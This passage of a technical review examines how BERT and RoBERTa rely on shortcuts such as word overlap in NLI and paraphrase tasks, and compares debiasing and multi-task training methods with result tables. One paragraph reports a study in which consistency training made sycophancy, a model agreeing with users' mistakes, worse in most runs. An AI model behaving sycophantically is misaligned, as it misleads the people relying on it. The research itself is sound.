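The clearest evidence that pre-training can help without counterexamples comes from *Learning Which Features Matter*, which sometimes included none in the training data. In one task, the label could depend on a grammatical rule (whether the main verb ended in "-ing") or a surface rule (whether the sentence contained the word "the"), and the two always agreed. RoBERTa-base, with about 30 billion words of pre-training, usually chose the grammatical rule in tasks involving the word "the", but across all 20 tasks it still chose the surface rule much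 of the time. A model with 1 billion words of pre-training generally needed counterexamples to make up between 0.1% and 0.3% of its training data before it switched to the grammatical rule. Models with 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. More pre-training therefore reduced the need for counterexamples, and sometimes eliminated it. The tasks were much simpler than NLI, which also requires knowledge of the world, so a model may need far more pre-training to prefer the right rule in NLI.

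Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that pre-training helps with extrapolation but not with biased training data. Their argument starts from a linear classifier with weights w. Each step of gradient descent changes w by a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs all lie in a subspace W, the part of w at right angles to W never changes. Provided the loss has a minimum, training therefore ends at

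ŵ = w* + P w_init

where w* depends only on the training data, w_init is the starting point, and P keeps only the part of a vector at right angles to W. Pre-training changes w_init, so it can affect the classifier's answers only on inputs that differ from the training data in some new direction. If the data already contain every combination of features, as when a few cats appear outdoors among many indoors, the data alone determine the result.

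Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments with images gave mostly the same result. They gave some training photos a tint that matched the label and tested the models on photos with random tints. Pre-trained models did only about as well as their accuracy on ordinary data would predict, except when 90% of the training photos had the matching tint. Pre-training did help then. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that counterexamples had become so rare that handling them was close to extrapolation, and that the same is true of Tu and colleagues' results. MNLI has few counterexamples, so it fits this description well.

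On this view the two conclusions are compatible, but the theorem cannot be used to calculate how many counterexamples a model like BERT needs. It covers a linear classifier with a fixed set of features, whereas fine-tuning also changes BERT's features. The theorem also does not guarantee that what a model retains from pre-training will outweigh a shortcut, and in the removal test it evidently did not.

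If pre-training does not remove a bias in the data, fine-tuning on a small unbiased dataset may work better than fine-tuning on a large biased one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by training models to classify hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. They edited the hair colour in photos of women to make a balanced training set of 64 examples. A pre-trained model fine-tuned on this set was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, and it also generalised to photos of men, which the small set did not include.

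## What do methods aimed directly at shortcuts achieve?

Methods designed to stop a model using a shortcut typically raise BERT-base's accuracy on HANS by 6 to 13 points, but most also lower its accuracy on MNLI by about one to four points. Multi-task training should be judged against these gains as well as against ordinary fine-tuning. Adding counterexamples to the training set can raise HANS accuracy much further, but only for a shortcut that someone has already identified.

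### Adding counterexamples

After training on 30,000 extra pairs from the HANS templates, BERT got a near-perfect score on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI, where it scored 84.4% with the extra pairs and 84.1% without them. But one of the older networks, which makes little use of word order, fell from 72.4% to 66.0% on MNLI.

To check whether BERT had learned more than the templates, the HANS paper left some templates out of the added data and tested BERT on those. BERT did well on some of them, such as sentences that begin with an adverb like "certainly" or "probably". But when the added data left out the passive sentences that do entail their hypotheses, BERT got none of them right. The data still contained many passive sentences where entailment was the wrong answer, so BERT may have learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis. The added pairs also helped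 on a separate test made of comparisons ("X is more cheerful than Y"). They helped a lot on short sentences but only modestly on long ones.

Automatic augmentation that targets no particular shortcut improves HANS accuracy much less. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) doubled the size of MNLI in several ways. Paraphrasing the hypotheses raised HANS accuracy from 63.8% to 66.5%, while swapping premise and hypothesis or replacing words with synonyms slightly lowered it. Adding three other human-written NLI datasets to the MNLI training data helped more, raising RoBERTa-base's HANS accuracy from 72.0% to 77.0% without lowering its MNLI accuracy.

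### Product of experts

Many debiasing methods first train a second, biased model that can do little except follow the shortcut. For HANS, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built one from features such as the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. They then trained the main model in combination with it, which is called product of experts. The training loss depends on the combined prediction

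p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

where p and b are the probabilities that the main model and the biased model give to each label. Training changes only the main model, and at test time the main model works alone.

Suppose the biased model gives "entailment" a probability of 90% and the other two labels 5% each, while the main model gives all three equal probability. The combined probability of the right answer is then 90% if "entailment" is correct and 5% if "neutral" is correct. The gradient is proportional to one minus this probability, so the main model learns little from the first example, and the gradient is 9.5 times as large for the second, which is a counterexample to the shortcut.

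Clark and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that, once the label is known, the shortcut features are independent of everything else in the input. In that case

p(label | input) ∝ p(label | everything else) × p(label | shortcut) / p(label)

The biased model supplies the shortcut term, which leaves the main model to learn the first one. (The three labels in MNLI are about equally common, so p(label) makes no difference.)

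The method can fail when the assumption is wrong. In one test, Clark and colleagues added a cue to MNLI that usually matched the label, along with a marker that showed when the cue was random. The main model learned to cancel out the biased model's prediction on examples with the marker, so it treated the cue as evidence against the label it suggested. On test examples with the marker, it gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the cue would have given it 33%.

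They proposed a variant that learns how much weight to give the biased model on each example. This fixed the problem in the planted-cue test, but the variant can also learn to ignore the biased model and learn the shortcut itself. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports that the variant scored 64.9% on HANS, against 69.2% for the plain product.

### Confidence regularisation

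Product of experts tends to lower in-distribution accuracy because the model learns less from examples that the shortcut solves, and those are most of the dataset. Utama and colleagues' alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps every example but makes the model less certain about the ones that a shortcut could solve. It has four steps:

1. Train a model in the ordary way, to serve as a teacher.
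2. Train a biased model on the shortcut features, and record the probability β that it gives to the correct label of each example.
3. Raise the teacher's probabilities for that example to the power 1 − β, and rescale them to add up to 1.
4. Train a fresh copy of the model to reproduce these softened probabilities instead of the original labels.

If the teacher gives the three labels 95%, 4% and 1%, and β is 0.9, the targets become about 42%, 31% and 27%. If β is 0.1, the first target falls only to 93%. The order of the labels never changes, so the model still learns which answer is best.

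With BERT-base, this raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% and left MNLI accuracy at 84.3%. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% on the subsequence part of HANS, but only from 72.4% to 73.3% on the lexical overlap part.

Confidence regularisation was weaker on paraphrase identification. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports that F1 for the non-paraphrases in PAWS was 17.6 with ordinary training, 30.9 with confidence regularisation and 61.2 with product of experts. The two methods lowered F1 for paraphrases in QQP from 87.9 to 85.0 and 84.3 respectively, so confidence regularisation does not always preserve in-distribution performance.

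### Finding hard examples without naming the shortcut

Another method uses the biased model to reweight examples. It multiplies each example's loss by 1 − β, where β is the probability the biased model gives the correct label, so examples that the shortcut solves count for less. With word-overlap features, this raised HANS accuracy to 69.2% and lowered MNLI accuracy by about one point. Reweighting needs some examples that the biased model gets clearly wrong. When Clark and colleagues planted a cue that only ruled out one of the three labels, the biased model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were almost equal and reweighting did little.

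All these methods require someone to name the shortcut, since the biased model uses hand-picked features. Several later methods get a biased model from the data instead, on the theory that a model with little data or capacity will learn mostly superficial rules. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on only 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs. The resulting shallow models scored 79% to 85% on validation examples that a word-overlap model could solve, compared with 56% to 59% on the rest. The gap was similar for cues in the hypothesis, so one shallow model can capture several shortcuts.

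Using the shallow model to reweight examples raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 68.6% but lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 81.4%, probably because the shallow model downweights more examples than a hand-built one does. Making the weights gradually more equal during training recovered about a point on MNLI without lowering HANS accuracy. But when a model trained this way on QQP and the weights became fully equal by the end, its PAWS scores fell back to those of ordinary training. A model can therefore learn a shortcut late in training, even after it has concentrated on harder examples.

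*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) used a different kind of weak model, a version of BERT with 11 million parameters trained on the whole dataset. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021), Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues replaced the separate weak model with a small classifier attached to the third of BERT's twelve layers, which mostly represents words and simple syntax. They trained the classifier alongside the main model, used the classifier's predictions to weight the examples, and added random noise to the words it relied on most.

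*Just Train Twice* (2021) is simpler still. It trains a model normally, finds the training examples the model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. It does not need group labels for the training data, though it may use them for a small validation set. The method depends on the first model making informative mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava could not use it on the online comments in CivilComments because BERT got only about 3% of the examples wrong. In their tests, BERT also did worse on SNLI after training on MNLI with this method, falling from 80.1% to 75.4%.

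In minimax training, the weights change throughout. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, train two networks against each other:

min over θ, max over φ of Σ g_φ(x_i, y_i) · loss(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

The main model is trained to reduce the weighted loss, while a small network sets each example's weight to increase it. The main model first trains normally for three epochs, so that it learns the shortcuts and makes large errors on counterexamples. The researchers add a constant to every weight so that no example drops out of training. Without the constant, results on challenge sets were similar, but in-distribution accuracy fell further.

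The table gives results for BERT-base. Ordinary fine-tuning scored between 61.1% and 62.6% on HANS in these studies, and about 84.4% on MNLI.

| Method | Source | Shortcut named in advance? | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts, overlap features | Clark and colleagues | Yes | 67.9% | 82.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | Utama and colleagues | Yes | 69.1% | 84.3% |
| Product of experts, weak model | *Learning from others' mistakes* | No | 68.8% | 81.4% |
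| Reweighting, shallow model, gradually equalised | Utama and colleagues | No | 69.7% | 82.3% |
| Reweighting and noise | Ghaddar and colleagues | No | 71.2% | 83.2% |
| Minimax training | Korakakis and Vlachos | No | 72.8% | 83.6% |

Naming the shortcut in advance gives no clear advantage here. However, Ghaddar and colleagues chose their settings using the challenge sets, which requires some knowledge of the shortcut. HANS scores also vary so much between runs that differences of two or three points between methods mean little.

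A better pre-trained model helps about as much as any of these methods. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-base scored 74.1% on HANS with ordinary fine-tuning, higher than every debiased BERT-base in the table. Combining a better model with a debiasing method can help further to some extent, since minimax training raised RoBERTa-large from 74.9% to 79.1%.

Results on PAWS are less impressive. Minimax training raised BERT-base's accuracy from 36.0% to 53.7%, still well below the 69% or so it would get by always answering "non-paraphrase". It also lowered the QQP score by 2.9 points. On SQuAD, it raised F1 from 54.1 to 57.4 for passages with a distracting sentence added by the AddSent procedure, but lowered F1 from 88.7 to 86.5 on ordinary questions.

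### Using groups or several sources of data

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) uses group labels in place of a biased model. For NLI, the groups can be the combinations of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. Training then minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss:

min over θ, max over g of (average loss on group g)

This requires knowing the shortcut and labelling every training example with its group, which can be expensive when a program cannot detect the feature.

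Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) fails when applied naively to large networks. These networks can fit every training example, so the loss approaches zero in all groups, leaving little difference between the worst group and the rest. With a strong penalty on large weights, or with early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on one NLI task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

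Some loss of average accuracy may be unavoidable. In the two-feature model described earlier, the linear rule with the best worst-group accuracy ignores the spurious feature, by symmetry. Its average accuracy is about 5 points below the best possible. A lower in-distribution score therefore doesn't by itself show that a debiasing method has failed.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs no description of the shortcut, but it does need training data from several sources, called environments, in which the shortcut is not equally reliable. The usual version minimises

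Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where R_e is the average loss in environment e and w multiplies all the model's scores. The second term is large if making the scores bigger or smaller would reduce the loss in that environment. Suppose a cue matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. A model that relies on the cue should be more confident in the first than in the second, so no single scale suits both. A feature that is equally reliable in both environments does not create this conflict.

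Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created shortcuts in three ways: adding words that depended on the label, adding words that shared a hidden cause with the label, and biasing the selection of examples. The shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and pointed to the wrong answer at test time. In all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, IRM was more accurate than ordinary training on the reversed shortcut, by 7 to 58 points, but less accurate in-distribution, by 2 to 12 points. On book reviews with label-dependent words, for example, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2% with the shortcut reversed, but fell from 81.4% to 75.8% in-distribution.

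IRM also worked against a shortcut that the researchers did not insert, the association between gender and profession in short biographies. They chose pairs of professions and sampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other. When they reversed the association at test time, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 78.8% with IRM and 43.4% with ordinary training.

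These experiments trained only a linear output layer on a frozen encoder, and Grunenwald and colleagues warn that IRM may work less well when the whole network is trained. The larger difficulty is finding suitable environments. They cite a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov in which IRM gave limited benefits on MNLI with the genres as environments, and did better when the environments were built to differ in a known bias. This fits the suspicion that crowdworkers following similar instructions produced similar shortcuts in every genre. IRM cannot detect a shortcut that is equally strong in every environment, so in practice someone may still need to know what the shortcut is.

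### Finding shortcuts automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK tries to automate the whole process of finding and removing shortcuts. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and suggests superficial patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation", each written as a one-line program that returns true or false. UNMASK runs these programs on the training set to find which patterns are associated with a label, then confirms the associations on a second portion of the data.

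The next step tests whether a trained classifier uses each pattern. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and the researchers measure whether the classifier becomes less likely to give the associated label. In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 had kept the right label. Of ten patterns found in MNLI, including three versions of word overlap, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. As a control, the researchers ran the test on film reviews, where words like "excellent" are legitimate evidence of sentiment, and found no shortcuts.

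Existing debiasing methods then use these patterns as input. Product of experts raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%, and a version that also balances the groups reached 65.0%. On MNLI, both stayed within 1.2 points of ordinary training. The gains are larger than those in the table above, but the starting point was about 10 points lower and the final scores are no better. Those scores are also averages over only three runs, with a standard deviation of about 4 points.

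The best debiasing method depended on the dataset. On CivilComments, freezing the encoder and retraining only the output layer on balanced groups worked best. This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above a published 70.1% for the same method with hand-labelled groups. On NLI, retraining the output layer did not help, perhaps because word order affects the encoder's representation in ways that a new output layer cannot correct. UNMASK cannot find shortcuts that are hard to express as a short program, such as a writing style.

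### Consistency training

Consistency training trains a model to give consistent answers across different samples or phrasings of a prompt, often without human labels. It could in principle entrench a shortcut, because a model that always follows the same wrong rule is consistent. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on restaurant reviews in which a mention of "ambiance" was associated with a particular range of ratings, applied consistency training, and then tested the models on reviews where the association was reversed.

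In the paper's experiments, consistency training had no systematic effect on learned shortcuts. For methods that fine-tune a model on its own selected or revised answers, reliance on the shortcut fell in 50% of 173 runs. Two methods that train directly on pairs of prompts, with and without a misleading cue, had larger average effects but in opposite directions, and neither effect was statistically significant. The entrenchment in the paper's title applies mainly to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, which became worse in about three quarters of runs.

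### Does removing shortcuts teach the task?

A model trained to avoid one shortcut may rely more on another. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, product of experts aimed at word overlap raised HANS accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%. It also lowered accuracy on several other challenge sets, including a drop from 73.9% to 70.1% on one that targets cues in the hypothesis. Combining the biased models for word overlap, hypothesis cues and sentence length in a single training run left HANS accuracy below the original 63.8%. Averaging three separately debiased models worked better, but takes three times the computation.

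Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested debiasing methods on six artificial datasets, each with two planted cues, one that the methods targeted and one that they did not. They measured how often BERT's answers matched each cue in balanced data, where a model that ignored the cue would match it half the time. On a commonsense task about what a pronoun refers to, BERT with ordinary training matched the targeted cue 92% of the time and the untargeted cue 73%. After debiasing with reweighting or product of experts, it matched the targeted cue about 47% of the time but the untargeted cue 100%. Both methods increased reliance on the untargeted cue in all six datasets, while confidence regularisation did so in only three.

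Their second experiment removed the hidden cue, so that debiasing dealt with every shortcut the researchers had planted. Debiasing still did not give BERT abilities it lacked. BERT scored between 50% and 53% on the commonsense task, where guessing gives 50%, and stayed at chance on a task about whether sums of numbers were divisible by 7, 11 or 13. Results were mixed on the four tasks that BERT could learn. Reweighting raised accuracy from 87% to 96% on an easier task, deciding which of two number sequences began with the larger number, but all three debiasing methods lowered accuracy on the other three tasks, by 0.3 to 15 points.

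Lack of ability is a less likely explanation for BERT's errors on HANS, since BERT does well there after training on suitable examples. For harder tasks, a method has to both discourage the shortcut and provide information about the core feature. An auxiliary task might add that information, which reweighting the target dataset cannot do.

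## Does training on related sentence-pair tasks help?

In Tu and colleagues' experiments, training on related sentence-pair tasks raised BERT-base's accuracy by about 6 points on HANS and 10 points on PAWS-QQP. RoBERTa-base gained nearly as much on PAWS-QQP but nothing on HANS. The PAWS-QQP gain depends heavily on a few hundred counterexamples in the target dataset, and both models still score very low on PAWS-QQP. The experiments also don't show whether the gains came from the extra tasks or just from the extra data.

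### Why sharing an encoder might save examples

Tu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect a gain. If several tasks share an encoder, every task's data helps to train it, so each task may need fewer examples of its own. Rich Caruana's work on multi-task learning in the 1990s used extra tasks in this way to improve performance on one fixed task. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, first published in 2000, proved a bound for tasks that share a set of features. The number of examples that each task needs is at most of the order

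m = O(a + b/n)

Here n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures how complex the possible sets of features are. A single task needs the full a + b examples, but many tasks can divide b among them.

In a neural network, a depends on the number of weights in each head, and b on the number in the shared encoder. Baxter (2019), in *Learning Model Bias*, a short paper from the mid-1990s, gives the saving as a ratio:

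gain ≈ (W_head + W_shared) / (W_head + W_shared/n)

If the heads contain most of the weights, the ratio is close to 1 and sharing barely reduces the number of examples needed. BERT-base has about 110 million shared weights and only about 2,300 in an NLI head, so its ratio is almost exactly n. If that ratio is taken literally, training on four datasets would cut the number of examples needed from each to a quarter.

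A small experiment in the same paper shows another possible benefit. A network learned functions of ten bits, where the output depended only on how many of the bits were 1. After training on 131 examples of one function, it gave the right answer for every input. But its internal features did not distinguish inputs with two, three and four 1s, because that function never required it. With 13 tasks and only 31 examples of each, the features separated all the cases. Similarly, an encoder trained on MNLI alone may not learn distinctions that MNLI rarely requires, such as who did what to whom. An auxiliary task that requires these distinctions could make the encoder learn them.

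The theory guarantees very little for a model like BERT. With four tasks, b/n is still about 27 million examples per task, roughly 70 times the size of MNLI. Baxter expects real networks to do much better than this worst case, but then the formula no longer predicts how much multi-task training reduces the number of examples needed. Auxiliary tasks may also have less to contribute because the encoder has already learned a great deal from pre-training.

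The bound also covers only the average error over all the tasks, on data from the same sources as the training data. A model could get all 727 of MNLI's complete-overlap counterexamples wrong and lose less than 0.2 points of accuracy on MNLI, or about 0.05 points averaged over four tasks. Tu and colleagues hypothesized that multi-task training also reduces the number of counterexamples a model needs, and they tested this by experiment.

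### The experiment

Tu and colleagues used two target tasks, each with its own auxiliary datasets:

| Target dataset | Auxiliary datasets (number of pairs) | Challenge sets |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | SNLI (549,000), QQP (364,000), PAWS (60,000) | HANS |
| QQP | MNLI (393,000), SNLI (549,000), HANS (30,000) | PAWS-QQP, PAWS-Wiki |

PAWS-Wiki is the part of PAWS made from Wikipedia sentences. Each model's training data included a challenge set for the other task, but none for its own target task. The researchers left out two paraphrase and similarity datasets, with 7,000 and 3,700 pairs, because they were much smaller than the others.

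All the losses had equal weight, and each batch contained 16 examples from the target dataset and at most 16 from the auxiliary ones. The other settings were the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives accuracies averaged over five seeds.

| Test set | BERT-base, single task | BERT-base, multi-task | RoBERTa-base, single task | RoBERTa-base, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5% | 83.7% | 87.4% | 86.4% |
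| HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| QQP | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| PAWS-QQP | 36.1% | 45.9% | 42.6% | 51.7% |
| PAWS-Wiki | 46.9% | 52.0% | 49.6% | 57.7% |

RoBERTa-large did not improve on HANS either, scoring 77.1% when trained on one task and 75.7% when trained on several. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa already generalises well enough from the counterexamples in MNLI. They also say that multi-task training does not hurt in-distribution performance. This holds for QQP, but both models lost about a point on MNLI, where scores varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points between runs.

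With multi-task training, BERT scored 68.2% on HANS, about the same as with product of experts or confidence regularisation. Unlike those methods, multi-task training did not need a model of the shortcut. But the auxiliary data included PAWS, a dataset built to counter a very similar shortcut.

Most of BERT's gain came from one part of HANS:

| Part of HANS | BERT-base, single task | BERT-base, multi-task | RoBERTa-base, single task | RoBERTa-base, multi-task |
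|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 75.8% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| Constituent | 59.1% | 61.9% | 70.0% | 64.8% |
| Subsequence | 52.7% | 53.1% | 63.9% | 63.5% |

The lexical overlap pairs account for about four fifths of the improvement. Most of MNLI's counterexamples are also of this type, so BERT improved mainly where the target dataset already had examples to learn from. The improvement on these pairs is more than a shift towards answering "non-entailment", because half of them are entailments and a model that scores 89.5% on them must get at least 79% of each half right.

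The HANS gain is probably real, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than Tu and colleagues report. They report p < 0.001, but one of their tables gives a standard deviation of 3.4 points for BERT's single-task scores on HANS, and another gives 0.2 points for what appear to be the same runs. The larger figure is more plausible, because scores on two of the three parts of HANS varied by almost 5 points between runs. With that figure, p is about 0.01.

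### Which examples produce the gain?

One possible explanation is that the challenge sets in the auxiliary data taught the encoder to attend to word order. To test this, Tu and colleagues removed one auxiliary dataset at a time and retrained BERT-base.

| Target dataset | Auxiliary dataset removed | Accuracy on challenge set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (tested on HANS) | None | 68.2% | |
| | PAWS | 64.6% | −3.6 |
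| | QQP | 63.2% | −5.0 |
| | SNLI | 66.9% | −1.3 |
| QQP (tested on PAWS-QQP) | None | 45.9% | |
| | HANS | 45.3% | −0.6 |
| | MNLI | 42.3% | −3.6 |
| | SNLI | 44.2% | −1.7 |

They conclude that the challenge sets are not much more helpful than the ordinary datasets. This is convincing for QQP, where removing HANS made almost no difference, but less so for MNLI. Removing PAWS reduced performance nearly as much as removing QQP, even though PAWS has only a sixth as many pairs. Without PAWS, BERT scored only 2.1 points higher on HANS than it did with no auxiliary tasks, and scores varied by about 3.5 points between runs, so the experiment does not show that ordinary auxiliary datasets alone help on HANS.

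The other explanation is that multi-task training helps the model learn more from the counterexamples in the target dataset. Tu and colleagues tested this with QQP as the target because the gains were larger there. They removed 228 non-paraphrase pairs with complete word overlap from QQP (about 0.06% of the dataset) and, in a separate run, the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, one of the auxiliary datasets. As controls, they removed the same numbers of random examples.

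| Removed from the training data | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3% |
| 228 counterexamples from QQP | 38.2% |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 45.0% |
| 727 counterexamples from MNLI | 44.3% |

Removing the counterexamples from QQP lowered accuracy by 7.7 points but did not change the ordinary QQP score. Removing those from MNLI lowered accuracy about as much as removing random pairs did. Tu and colleagues conclude that multi-task training works by helping a model generalise better from counterexamples in the target dataset, but does not let it extrapolate to patterns missing from that dataset.

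The first half of the conclusion is well supported, but the second half depends on a comparison that the paper does not report. Tu and colleagues describe 38.2% as only marginally better than single-task training, which scored 36.1%. But the single-task model had trained on the full QQP dataset, including the 228 counterexamples. Without them it might have scored closer to 31%, which is what a model gets by calling every pair a paraphrase. In that case, the auxiliary tasks would add about 7 points without the counterexamples, compared with about 10 points with them.

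The tests of auxiliary counterexamples are also incomplete. When the researchers removed the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, the auxiliary data still included HANS, which has 15,000 non-entailment pairs with complete word overlap. When they removed HANS, the counterexamples in MNLI and SNLI remained. They did not report a run without any auxiliary counterexamples, which may therefore matter more than either test suggests.

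### Have the models learned word order?

The multi-task models still do badly on PAWS-QQP. BERT scores 45.9% and RoBERTa 51.7%, while always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. On PAWS-Wiki, where Zhang and colleagues report that 44.2% of the pairs are paraphrases, the same answer would score about 56%. RoBERTa is slightly above this at 57.7%, and BERT is below it at 52.0%.

The models score so low because they label almost everything in PAWS a paraphrase. In a test by Utama and colleagues, a BERT-base model trained on QQP got 96.9% of the paraphrases in PAWS-QQP right but only 9.8% of the non-paraphrases. As on HANS, such a model could raise its score just by giving the other answer, here "not a paraphrase", more often.

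Tu and colleagues do not report separate scores for paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so this rough calculation uses Utama and colleagues' figures. If a random 31% of the model's "paraphrase" answers were changed to "non-paraphrase", accuracy would fall from 97% to 67% on paraphrases and rise from 10% to 38% on non-paraphrases. Because non-paraphrases are more common, overall accuracy on PAWS-QQP would rise by about 10 points, the same as BERT's gain from multi-task training.

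Random changes could account for much of the improvement on PAWS-QQP, but they probably do not explain all of the improvement on PAWS-Wiki. The labels in PAWS-Wiki are more evenly balanced, so the same random changes would add only about 2 points there if the model started with similar accuracies. BERT gained 5 points and RoBERTa gained 8, so the multi-task models seem to have learned something about which pairs are paraphrases.

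*Debiasing Masks* (2022) reports that BERT-base, trained on QQP with no auxiliary tasks, got 23.4% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS right and scored 44.3% overall. That is 8 points above Tu and colleagues' single-task score and less than 2 points below their multi-task score of 45.9%. Differences in training procedure between papers can thus change the score almost as much as adding three auxiliary datasets. This doesn't invalidate the comparison within Tu and colleagues' study, but ordinary fine-tuning could plausibly reach 45.9% too.

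### More tasks, more data or more training?

Multi-task training changed several things at once in Tu and colleagues' experiment. It added new tasks and roughly a million examples, some of them for the target task itself. Each batch also had 16 target examples instead of 32, so the model's weights changed about twice as often during each pass through the target data. The more frequent updates may not matter much, since single-task accuracy on the challenge sets levelled off around the tenth of 20 passes. A run with the smaller batches but no auxiliary data would have shown whether they do.

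The effect of extra data is easier to see when the added examples belong to the target task. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* merged up to four NLI datasets into one training set, so all examples went through the same head. The datasets were MNLI, SNLI, DNLI, which recasts other language tasks as NLI, and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), for which crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to fool a model. The table gives median accuracies over three runs of RoBERTa-base.

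| Training data | Training pairs | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 72.0% | 87.4% |
| MNLI + SNLI | 942,000 | 73.3% | 87.4% |
| MNLI + SNLI + DNLI | 1,192,000 | 75.1% | 87.7% |
| All four | 1,355,000 | 77.0% | 87.7% |

RoBERTa-base gained 5 points on HANS when trained on more NLI data, so a model can improve on HANS without a second task. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, the same model gained nothing from a mixture of NLI and paraphrase data. The two studies used different data and programs, so their results don't show that adding NLI data is better than multi-task training.

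The gain from merging is unreliable, however. When the researchers gave the smaller datasets more weight, accuracy on HANS was 74.7%, and when they weighted the datasets by how well a baseline model did on them, it was 75.5%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since HANS scores vary so much between runs. RoBERTa-large also did not improve, scoring 80.0% with MNLI alone and 79.6% with all four datasets. This matches Tu and colleagues' result for RoBERTa-large, and suggests that stronger pre-trained models benefit less on HANS from either kind of extra data.

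The amount of data seems to matter less than its content. Adding SNLI more than doubled the training set but raised RoBERTa-base's HANS accuracy by only 1.3 points. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, removing SNLI lowered BERT's accuracy by the same amount. SNLI's crowdworkers followed much the same instructions as MNLI's, so its pairs probably support many of the same shortcuts. Adding DNLI and then ANLI brought slightly larger gains from fewer examples. However, the datasets were added in only one order, so part of each gain may depend on the data already included.

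*WANLI* (2022) provides stronger evidence for the same point. WANLI is an NLI dataset that crowdworkers and a language model produced together. A model trained on WANLI alone did better on every out-of-distribution test than one trained on MNLI, SNLI and ANLI combined, which have nine times as many examples. Adding MNLI, a large ordinary dataset, to WANLI also made the model do worse. The paper suggests that this is because most examples in the larger datasets are easy to learn.

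Small amounts of well-targeted data can improve performance on PAWS much more than auxiliary tasks do. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS-QQP pairs to QQP, BERT-base scored 71.6% on about 10,000 other pairs. Tu and colleagues' 972,000 auxiliary examples brought BERT only to 45.9%. Targeted data from another source can also help. Zhang and colleagues trained DIIN, a pre-BERT network, on QQP and measured how well it ranked the paraphrases in PAWS-QQP above the other pairs. DIIN scored 32.4, where 100 is a perfect ranking. Adding about 49,000 PAWS pairs from Wikipedia raised the score to 58.5, and adding another 30,000 Wikipedia pairs made by swapping words raised it to 70.6. This score depends only on the order of the pairs, so a general tendency to answer "not a paraphrase" could not have produced the gain.

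### A similar test with pictures

Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, found that multi-task training improved performance on a different task, identifying an object in a photo from a written description. A model can often do this by looking for the things mentioned and ignoring word order. When the researchers showed people the descriptions with the words shuffled, a majority still picked the right object in 83.7% of the test items. The researchers called these items "easy" and the remaining 1,568 "hard".

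Crowdworkers then created a challenge set by reusing most of the words in each hard description to refer to another object in the same photo. For example, "The glass of water next to the saucer with the cup on it" became "The cup on the saucer, next to the glass of water". The resulting 3,704 descriptions serve much the same purpose for this task as PAWS does for paraphrase.

Akula and colleagues tried two auxiliary tasks with ViLBERT, a relative of BERT that takes both text and images. Both tasks involve answering questions about pictures. One used VQA, a general collection of such questions. The other used 1.42 million questions from the GQA dataset, chosen because they are about relations between objects, such as whether a boy in a red hat is standing next to a yellow bus.

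| Training | Full test set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 83.6% | 70.9% |
| Jointly with VQA | 82.1% | 70.8% |
| Jointly with GQA relation questions | 84.3% | 73.9% |
| VQA first, then descriptions | 84.1% | 73.0% |
| GQA relation questions first, then descriptions | 83.1% | 70.8% |

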